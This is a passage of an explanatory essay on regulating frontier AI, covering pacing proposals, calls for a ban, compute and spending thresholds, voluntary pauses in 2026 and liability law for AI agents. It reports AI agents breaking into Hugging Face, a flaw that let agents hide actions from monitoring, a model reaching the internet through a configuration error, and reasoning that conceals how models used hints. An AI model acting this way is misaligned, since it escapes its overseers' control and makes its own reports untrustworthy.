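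His November essay turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Under one proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power, but he doesn't say where to set them. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, its benefits are great and he believes developers can build it safely.

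Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. At 14 days each, the waits would total twelve weeks.

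Whether to slow down or stop depends mostly on what researchers could do with the extra time. Miotti says that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That follows if nobody has any idea how to control superintelligence, but it's too strong if another year of research has a reasonable chance of helping. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also points out that the worry about authoritarian states is an objection only to a pause that excludes them, and he would like Amodei to say whether he would want one that included everyone.

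### Who may take the risk

Another argument for restraint doesn't depend on how large the danger is. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (Current Affairs, September 2026) sets aside whether AI will cause extinction and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future when AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe.

If a man stores explosives in his garage next to a school, the parents can object that he is risking their children's lives for his own profit without asking them, even if he is very careful and the chance of an accident is one in a thousand. The same objection applies to a frontier AI developer, but the risk extends to everyone on Earth, and nobody can move away from it.

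Public permission would answer this objection even if the danger remained, which is why the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists public support as a separate condition. The objection would still apply if companies slowed down but chose the pace themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei partly agrees, since he says society must have a say in how people use AI.

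The democratic argument would no longer count against frontier development if a legislature voted to let it continue under safety rules. Carmakers and power companies also expose strangers to danger without asking each of them, and most people accept this because legislatures have set rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would still want frontier development stopped even after such a vote.

### Objections and answers

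Persuasion later published a rebuttal of Miotti's article. The rebuttal's author thinks the case for a ban rests on three ideas and disputes each of them: that intelligence can be measured and machines can overtake people in it, that AI can improve itself without limit, and that it will spontaneously develop its own goals.

The rebuttal argues that "intelligence" covers many different competencies and that calling someone intelligent is a subjective judgment, like calling someone beautiful. A machine that passes the bar exam isn't necessarily a competent lawyer. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about machines "smarter than humans". However, advocates of restraint can drop the word and talk about particular abilities, such as breaking into computers. A system with enough of these abilities could be dangerous even if it were a bad lawyer.

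On self-improvement, the author draws on a career that goes back almost to the beginning of computing. Early programmers wrote long sequences of simple commands. Later languages let them write something closer to what they meant, and software translated it. The author sees chatbots as the completion of this process, because people can now program a computer in plain English, though the person still decides what the program is for. The author also says that nearly all real processes level off.

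But the argument for restraint doesn't depend on AI improving without limit. If AI levelled off well beyond the point at which people could supervise it, they would still have lost control. And the comparison with programming languages fits an AI system that writes code to a person's specification much better than one that also chooses which experiments to run on its successor.

Another part of the rebuttal is that AI systems are now easier to understand than older software, because users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning is complete. They put hints in questions and measured how often models that used a hint to get their answer mentioned it in their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning can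 therefore be useful evidence, but it isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

As for goals, the author finds it preposterous that a machine would decide humanity was a nuisance and exterminate it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful system to harm people because it has a use for the resources they need to live, not out of hostility, much as a building company destroys an anthill without having anything against ants. This is still a prediction, and nobody has observed it on any such scale.

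Michael Vermeer of RAND objects to predictions of this kind. According to the Los Angeles Times, he recently said that forecasts of extinction pass for quantitative estimates by experts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* similarly calls the risk completely unquantifiable, but considers it unwise to dismiss the fears. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* notes that when someone pressed Coxon for details, he mentioned a new virus or an attack on critical infrastructure. The article considers these dangers serious, but describes them as crises that would not end civilisation.

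Advocates of restraint can reply that a forecast of survival also rests on assumptions nobody can fully test without building the system, and that Vermeer's own study couldn't rule out extinction. This is a reason to pay attention to the danger, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban, since there are many things we can't rule out that no one proposes to ban.

They can answer better with the parts of the argument that don't depend on extinction. People can check whether developers keep losing control of their agents and whether competition keeps them from slowing down. They can also check Amodei's warning about a botnet, since his twelve months end in September 2027. Vermeer's criticism therefore weakens Hubinger's 10% estimate much more than it weakens the case for modest limits, but the case for a permanent worldwide ban probably needs an estimate like Hubinger's.

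The Persuasion rebuttal also objects that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits. An AI system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses, and AI might help with asteroids, climate change or failing power grids. Amodei feels this loss personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

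Miotti answers that his ban would leave medical and scientific AI alone. This works if researchers can find the cures with systems well short of superintelligence, and nobody knows yet whether they can. Yudkowsky and Soares can't give this answer as easily, because their halt would cover much more research. They accept the loss, since they think a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Supporters of pacing say it would postpone the benefits by only a year or two.

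A rough calculation shows how much depends on the length of the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lose six million lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. A 30-year ban would have to lower it by more than two points. Someone who trusts Hubinger's estimate could easily justify either, whereas Vermeer would presumably say that nobody can know whether a 30-year ban would lower the chance by two points or not at all.

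The rebuttal opposes leaving AI to the market and suggests that independent experts should monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Amodei asks for much the same. If approval includes the power to refuse, both would let a regulator hold back a particular system, though neither supports a ban.

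## The case for regulating the companies that build frontier AI

A regulator who approves or refuses particular systems has to know where one system ends and the next begins, and which systems are worth examining. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a statute can settle either question for long. They want the law to cover the few large companies at the frontier and everything risky those companies do, whichever model is involved.

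They leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other rules, and admit they may disagree with each other about how strict the duties should be. At least for now, they mainly want a statute to provide information. Nobody knows how large the new risks are or when they will arrive, so the law should help the government and the public find out.

### Rules on use

Their example of a use-based rule is Texas HB 1709, which covered access to jobs as well as services and defined "decision" very broadly. Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a store manager on social media. The platform's algorithm picks who sees the advertisement, so it arguably makes a decision about access to employment, and the chain might have to write an impact assessment before posting. The same could happen if someone in its personnel office asked a chatbot to draft the job description.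 (Ball and Ramakrishnan tell this story about a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted as a user.)

The assessments would also have required answers to technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some companies would have given up on AI and others would have moved every decision about it to senior management. They think this would do real economic damage. Following the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they argue that the benefits of a general-purpose technology come mostly from many people trying it out in many places. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed similar bills.

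Much of this criticism is about drafting. A bill limited to final decisions on loans or medical claims would not cover the supermarket, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable for such decisions. Their other objection would apply even to a better-drafted bill. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the company that later uses it has little chance of noticing the fault, let alone correcting it. It also makes little sense to put the duty on users when the danger is that the system will blackmail them.

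### SB 1047 and the 10^26 threshold

California's SB 1047 put its duties on developers instead, and used training compute to decide which models counted. There were good reasons to use compute. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track the resources that large training runs need, and could roughly predict what a run would produce from "scaling laws", the observed relation between a model's inputs and its performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) adds that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply.

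But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is a proxy for how dangerous it is. Bullock and colleagues warn that a definition built on nested proxies can easily stop serving its purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. Most supporters of the bill defended this threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

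Legislators changed their minds about which mistakes the bill should guard against. In May 2024 it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. The May wording was meant to cover small models that turned out to be very capable. The final wording excluded those models, but it also kept the bill from covering ordinary models once computing became cheap.

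Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) warns of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). These objections are compatible, because a crude proxy can easily cover both too little and too much.

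Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that developers of a very powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reports. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the alternative he thought Newsom preferred, which was to regulate how AI is used. He argues that if developers may build systems unsafely, rules on use will come too late, because nobody can enforce them on every user, let alone on the systems themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with him on this point but disagree with him about what should trigger regulation.

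### How a small model slips under the line

In the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller model, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and at coding, which matters for hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

A rough calculation suggests that o1-mini's training fell well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that nobody has confirmed and that they may have published by accident. A developer would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach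 the threshold with a model of that size. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion, which would put o1-mini at about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out the later training that taught the model to reason, but that training would have to multiply the total about elevenfold to reach the threshold.

The example also shows a problem that lowering the threshold would not fix. Models of this kind do better on many tasks when they run for longer before answering, so a model's capability depends partly on how much computing power people use to run it. A threshold for training compute doesn't measure that, or how many copies are running. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are really safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

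The problem also affected large models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute in its main training phase than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If OpenAI had kept increasing compute at its earlier rate, the model would have needed about 10^27 operations. However, Epoch's researchers expected compute to grow again in the next generation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the best models will probably pass any threshold set today. But they think many models well behind the frontier will then pass it too, and a regulator with few experts will have to supervise them all.

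Lawmakers would also have to decide what to count. A developer may use one model to write practice problems for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or have an existing model design its successor. The total depends on which of these are counted, and two states could decide differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises earlier proposals that would count only the final, end-to-end training run or leave out discarded attempts, because developers could then hide substantial parts of their work. Regulators could not easily check the total either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

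A law could use dangerous abilities instead of compute to decide which developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. That would defeat the purpose of a law meant to produce information.

Compute can still be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that every threshold is imperfect, because risk rises gradually while a threshold splits companies into two groups. A developer that has trained one enormous model is very probably a frontier developer, even if its next dangerous product is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore think it is worth studying a compromise in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law.

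### What a company-wide rule would cover

Their preferred trigger is a developer's yearly research spending. Their sample statute sets the threshold at $1 billion and also covers anyone who plans to spend that much in the current year. It defines the covered research as developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, where the aim or foreseeable result is to match or exceed typical human reasoning across many kinds of task. The dollar figure is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on compute.

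The definition still depends on what sort of model a company is trying to build, so "frontier" remains somewhat vague. This matters less when regulating companies than when regulating models. It is usually clear what a company is doing when it spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, and the list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of their models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, because each takes years to develop and the manufacturer's later conduct doesn't usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. A bank's products depend on the bank's daily conduct, and a failure in its procedures can make a sound deposit risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like a bank deposit, because hundreds of millions of people may rely on a service that its developer keeps changing and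 attackers keep probing.

Some of the risks have little to do with any model's properties. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own powerful systems. An employee might sabotage the software that monitors a company's agents, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop them from taking such risks. Any of these could happen at a company that had tested every model perfectly and published the results.

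Other risks come from how a developer uses models it never releases. It might use a powerful model to trade on the financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the other systems and people involved. Or it might have a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it, which could be dangerous together even if each passed its own test.

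Events in 2026 support this part of the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, later reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Testing the model alone might not have revealed a weakness in the company's monitoring. A model-based statute could require developers to secure their test environments, but legislators would have to anticipate each such duty and attach it to a covered model.

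The duties could be light or heavy. At a minimum, a company would have to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it discovered in its models. It could do so at fixed intervals and before any major step, so nobody would need to decide whether an altered model counted as a new one. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear power regulation, with licences and constant inspection.

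In June 2026, Ball made a more specific proposal. The Trump administration had just set up a testing programme for frontier models, which it described as voluntary, and then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model. Ball's *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that the programme had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, the essay calls for a federal law making companies publish their safety plans, and for private auditors to check each company against its own plan. The government would certify the auditors and leave the reviews to them. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, doubts that enough qualified people would take the job, because AI companies pay the same people enormous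 sums to build models.

An audit of this kind is also limited by the quality of the plan it checks. A company with a weak plan could pass by following it, unless somebody else sets a minimum standard for plans.

### Small firms, divided budgets and willing giants

A spending trigger misses a firm that builds a dangerous model while spending little. The firm might copy abilities from a larger developer's model or start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection to their plan. They answer that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own law, but write that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, they suggest strengthening the defenses of hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure. They fear that strict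 controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

This is a serious limit. A company-based law covers the developers most likely to reach a dangerous ability first but does not address what happens once others catch up, so how much it accomplishes depends on how long that takes. Ball has since criticised open-weight models for another reason, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment at the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this and argues that the recent American measures against Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access and smuggled chips, which have little to do with open weights.

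Companies might also divide their research among affiliates so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond persuasively that banking regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that courts can look behind a company that exists only to avoid a duty. With so few developers at the frontier, new subsidiaries each spending $900 million would also be hard to miss. Reclassifying expenses would be easier. A company that uses the same chips to serve customers and run experiments could book most of the cost as customer service, so a spending rule needs accounting standards almost as much as a compute rule does.

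A rule for whole companies may also cover too much. Kristian Stout, responding to a later essay by Ball, asks whether a proposed fix targets the place where the risk arises or just gives policymakers "a very large hammer labeled 'AI'" (*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, 2026). A developer's harmless translation tool would fall under the same statute as its most capable agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the duties need only apply to risky activities, but then someone has to define which activities are risky.

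Some people are suspicious of such a law because large companies may welcome it. Ball is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, though he wrote the 2025 paper well before he announced the move in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Big companies often favour regulation because they can afford lawyers and their smaller rivals can't. A $1 billion trigger largely removes that advantage, since it exempts the smaller rivals. The companies could still gain if they wrote the standards themselves, or if a mild federal law replaced stricter state ones. ARI would therefore give the government the final say over standards, and would let a federal law displace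 state rules only if it met certain minimum conditions.

### What companies did without being forced

A binding law is worth passing only if companies wouldn't do much the same without one. Ball has some sympathy for waiting. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", which sounds much like Ferguson's view. Both sides can find support in the companies' conduct in 2026.

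Anthropic had promised for years to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February it dropped that promise, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. ARI alleges more broadly that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

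The delays in June were different because the government imposed them, or seemed to. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says that officials put export controls on Fable and lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic adjusted the model's protections. Officials also appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to its new model.

After the attack on Hugging Face, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

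In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It sent teams of agents to look for other ways out. They found several, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when it had done enough to resume. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses affecting OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI told them it had fixed these weaknesses, but The Straits Times reports that the two evaluators had not verified this.

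The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence for voluntary restraint. Ball argues that developers earn back the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on the market, so withholding a finished one is expensive. But the decision followed a summer of public break-ins, and the FTC was already investigating the company, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without that scrutiny.

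These cases suggest that developers will stop briefly once something has gone wrong, and sometimes give up revenue to do it, but they have been much less willing to bind themselves in advance. Anthropic's stated condition about competitors explains why. It also supports passing a statute, since a law can hold a company's rivals to the same promise.

The White House accord of 29 September was an attempt to get a common promise from AI companies without a law. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside Trump, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each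 company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks the monitoring, an independent auditor assesses it, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These duties fall on companies and are close to the middle of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits.

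Administration officials later met the signatories to set deadlines for some of these steps, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date too. Missing a deadline breaks no law, and the deadlines don't apply to developers that didn't sign. According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

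## Whether it matters if AI has a mind

Companies that signed the White House accord are to monitor their models for hacking, among other things. People don't monitor simple tools such as hammers for this. Ferguson could reply that a model is a complicated tool but still has no will of its own, and the argument then often turns to whether AI has a mind. People can mean at least three things by this: that a system is conscious, that it can bear responsibility, or that it pursues goals its operator did not choose. One of these could be true of a system without the others.

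### Consciousness, responsibility and unchosen goals

A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system, as it does to be a person with a toothache. Experts disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

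Responsibility depends partly on what a society decides. American courts can convict a corporation, even though it feels nothing, and they don't convict two-year-olds. A legislature can't create moral blame so easily, because most people think blame makes sense only for someone who can understand why an act was wrong.

Whether a system pursues goals that nobody chose is a question about its behaviour, not whether it has a mind. In the hospital example, the billing firm never chose a break-in. If the contractor's password had also failed and the agent had tried a third way in, an observer could fairly say it was pursuing a goal without deciding whether it felt frustrated. The lawyer Matthew Scherer drew this distinction in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He used "autonomous" for machines that act independently of direct human instruction, and noted that he didn't mean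 to imply they were conscious or self-aware. He still thought autonomy might make *ex post* rules ineffective, because designers might be unable to foresee or control what such machines do.

People who want the law to bind operators need only the claim about responsibility, since their argument from deterrence works whether or not the machine is conscious. But those who also conclude that the law can leave the technology alone have to show that operators can control unchosen goals. Advocates of restraint need only show that operators can't control such goals and that the results would be very bad. Ball and Ramakrishnan can stay neutral on whether models behave like tools, because a company's procedures can be careless either way.

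Ferguson may therefore be right that agents have no desires and cannot be guilty of anything, without having shown what they will do next.

### Guns, explosives and smallpox

Even if AI has no mind in any of these senses, it doesn't follow that the law should regulate only the people who use it. The Italian newspaper Domani compares the claim that AI is only a tool, with humans always making the final decisions, to the National Rifle Association's slogan against gun regulation: "Guns don't kill people. People kill people." Domani notes that American liberals have disputed the slogan's logic for decades.

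American law already departs from the slogan for the most dangerous things. Since 1986, federal law has barred private citizens from acquiring machine guns, except those lawfully registered before the ban. Buying explosives requires a federal licence or permit. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass a security check. Keeping smallpox virus without official authority is a serious crime even if the virus never leaves storage. Lawmakers adopted these rules because a great many people might have died before anyone could be punished for misuse, not because they thought the items had intentions.

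Of these, smallpox is also the closest to what advocates of restraint fear. A gun does nothing until somebody fires it, whereas an escaped virus copies itself and spreads without anyone directing it. The virus has no mind, so a thing can be out of its owner's control without having a will.

The comparison doesn't prove that AI belongs in the same category as smallpox. A machine gun has few good uses for private citizens, while a general-purpose model has a vast number, which makes it more like the pencils in Ferguson's dissent. However, lawmakers also restrict some very useful things. The European Union lets farmers buy concentrated ammonium nitrate as fertiliser but keeps it from the general public, because people have made bombs with it. Whether to restrict something depends on how much harm it could do before anyone stopped it and how much good people would lose without it. Calling it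 a tool doesn't help to estimate either. Ferguson's own position is more careful than the slogan, since he would let the law forbid some products outright.

### Tigers, employees and children

An operator might make the opposite argument, that it isn't to blame because the system acted on its own. Courts have long dealt with harm done by animals and people, which do act on their own, and they seldom accept that argument as a complete excuse. The American rules vary by state, but they are roughly as follows.

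A private owner who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, which means the owner must pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The rule exists because a tiger acts independently, and anyone who brings one into a neighbourhood knows that nobody can fully control it. The traditional rule for dogs and other domestic animals is milder. Their owners are strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the particular animal was unusually dangerous. Otherwise, the victim has to prove carelessness. Many states have since passed statutes that make owners pay for dog bites regardless of what they knew.

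Employees clearly have minds, yet employers must pay for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". When a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the company pays even if it trained the driver well and forbade speeding. It usually doesn't pay if the driver had left the route to visit a friend two towns away.

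The law treats parents most leniently. They generally don't owe damages just because their child broke something, but they do if they supervised the child carelessly, for example by leaving a loaded gun within reach. Many states also make them pay limited sums for damage their child causes deliberately. An AI developer can't easily claim the same leniency because, unlike a parent, it designs and sells the system that causes the harm.

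Under the tiger rule, the hospital would only have to show that the agent caused the damage, and whoever counted as its keeper would pay. Under the traditional dog rule, the hospital would also have to show that the billing firm or the developer had reason to know that such agents use stray passwords. Such knowledge became much harder to deny after the summer of 2026. The employee rule would probably make the billing firm pay, since the agent broke in to do its assigned job. The firm would have a better defence if the agent had abandoned the invoices and used the hospital's servers to mine cryptocurrency.

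These rules determine who pays when a tiger harms someone, but not whether people should be allowed to own tigers. Congress addressed that question separately in 2022, when it barred most private citizens from acquiring big cats. Owners are still strictly liable for harm their tigers cause.

### Risky agents without intentions

Some liability depends on what the wrongdoer intended. If the AI system is treated as the wrongdoer and has no intentions, a company might escape liability by giving it a job that a person used to do. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale try to close this gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They assume that AI programs, at least current ones, don't have intentions as humans do. They compare a program to a legal agent, meaning someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Here, the principal is whoever uses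 or provides the AI.

Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques from existing law. The first is to treat a program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did, much as courts treat a person who knew that an injury was practically certain. The second is to ignore intention and compare conduct with an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law would require proof that a human knew of a danger or recklessly ignored it, they would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. If humans doing the same work are held to a higher standard, as a trustee managing someone else's money is, they would keep that standard when a program does the work. They think nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

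This is stricter than the law for people, and Ayres and Balkin defend the difference. Courts often consider a human defendant's state of mind to protect freedom. In the United States, a politician who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because otherwise people would be afraid to criticise politicians. A program has no political liberty to lose and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply.

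Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that is asked about someone's crimes and responds with a list of invented ones. They would treat the chatbot as a product with a possible design defect rather than as a careless journalist, since it doesn't research anything. They would ask whether its makers chose the training data carefully, tested the model and installed filters. A user who published the list would have a separate duty to check it first. In 2023, Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Ayres and Balkin would also consider the company's precautions, but they wouldn't accept a warning as a substitute for careful design.

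This approach doesn't require anyone to show that AI is harmless or predictable. It includes the decision to use AI at all among the choices the law should examine, so a court could in principle find that no reasonable company would have run a particular agent, however good its filters were. But the court would normally find this after the agent had hurt somebody.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also assign responsibility without making AI a legal person, but they are more willing to describe an AI system's conduct as intentional. They separate whether a system has legal status from how courts should attribute its conduct, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when that conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A judge could then find that the billing agent broke in deliberately and still hold a company liable.

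### What legislatures have done

California's Assembly Bill 316 applies to civil suits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The legislature ruled out this defence even though the statute recognises that AI can act autonomously, defining it as a system "that varies in its level of autonomy" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

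The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so a hospital in California would still have to prove carelessness or find some other ground for its claim. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. The billing firm could point to the contractor who left a password in public code. It could also argue that nobody could have known what the agent would do, which may be nearly as useful in court as blaming the agent. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, anticipates that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new or obscure, and argues that this misplaces responsibility. Courts could avoid the problem by asking whether some kind of break-in was foreseeable, without requiring anyone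 to have predicted the exposed password.

Other states have declared that AI can't be a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee had done so by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's legislators were thinking mainly of animals and the environment, and they included AI before ChatGPT existed. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

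Newer bills also deny that AI can be conscious. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that being able to speak would not make a donkey human. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* listed it as still in a House committee in March 2026, and AI Frontiers didn't count it among the enacted laws in September. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

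A ban on personhood stops manufacturers from shifting liability onto a machine, as Bryson and her colleagues feared they would. But AI systems never had legal personhood, so AI Frontiers expects the bans mainly to stop judges from recognising it one day. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these bans don't make companies more accountable, since the law can already hold several parties responsible. California's statute would help the hospital more than Utah's, because it removes an argument that a company might actually use. The clauses on consciousness would not affect what an agent does with a stolen password. Rost also objects that legislators are permanently settling an open scientific question. He would have the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them.

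### Legal duties for the agent itself

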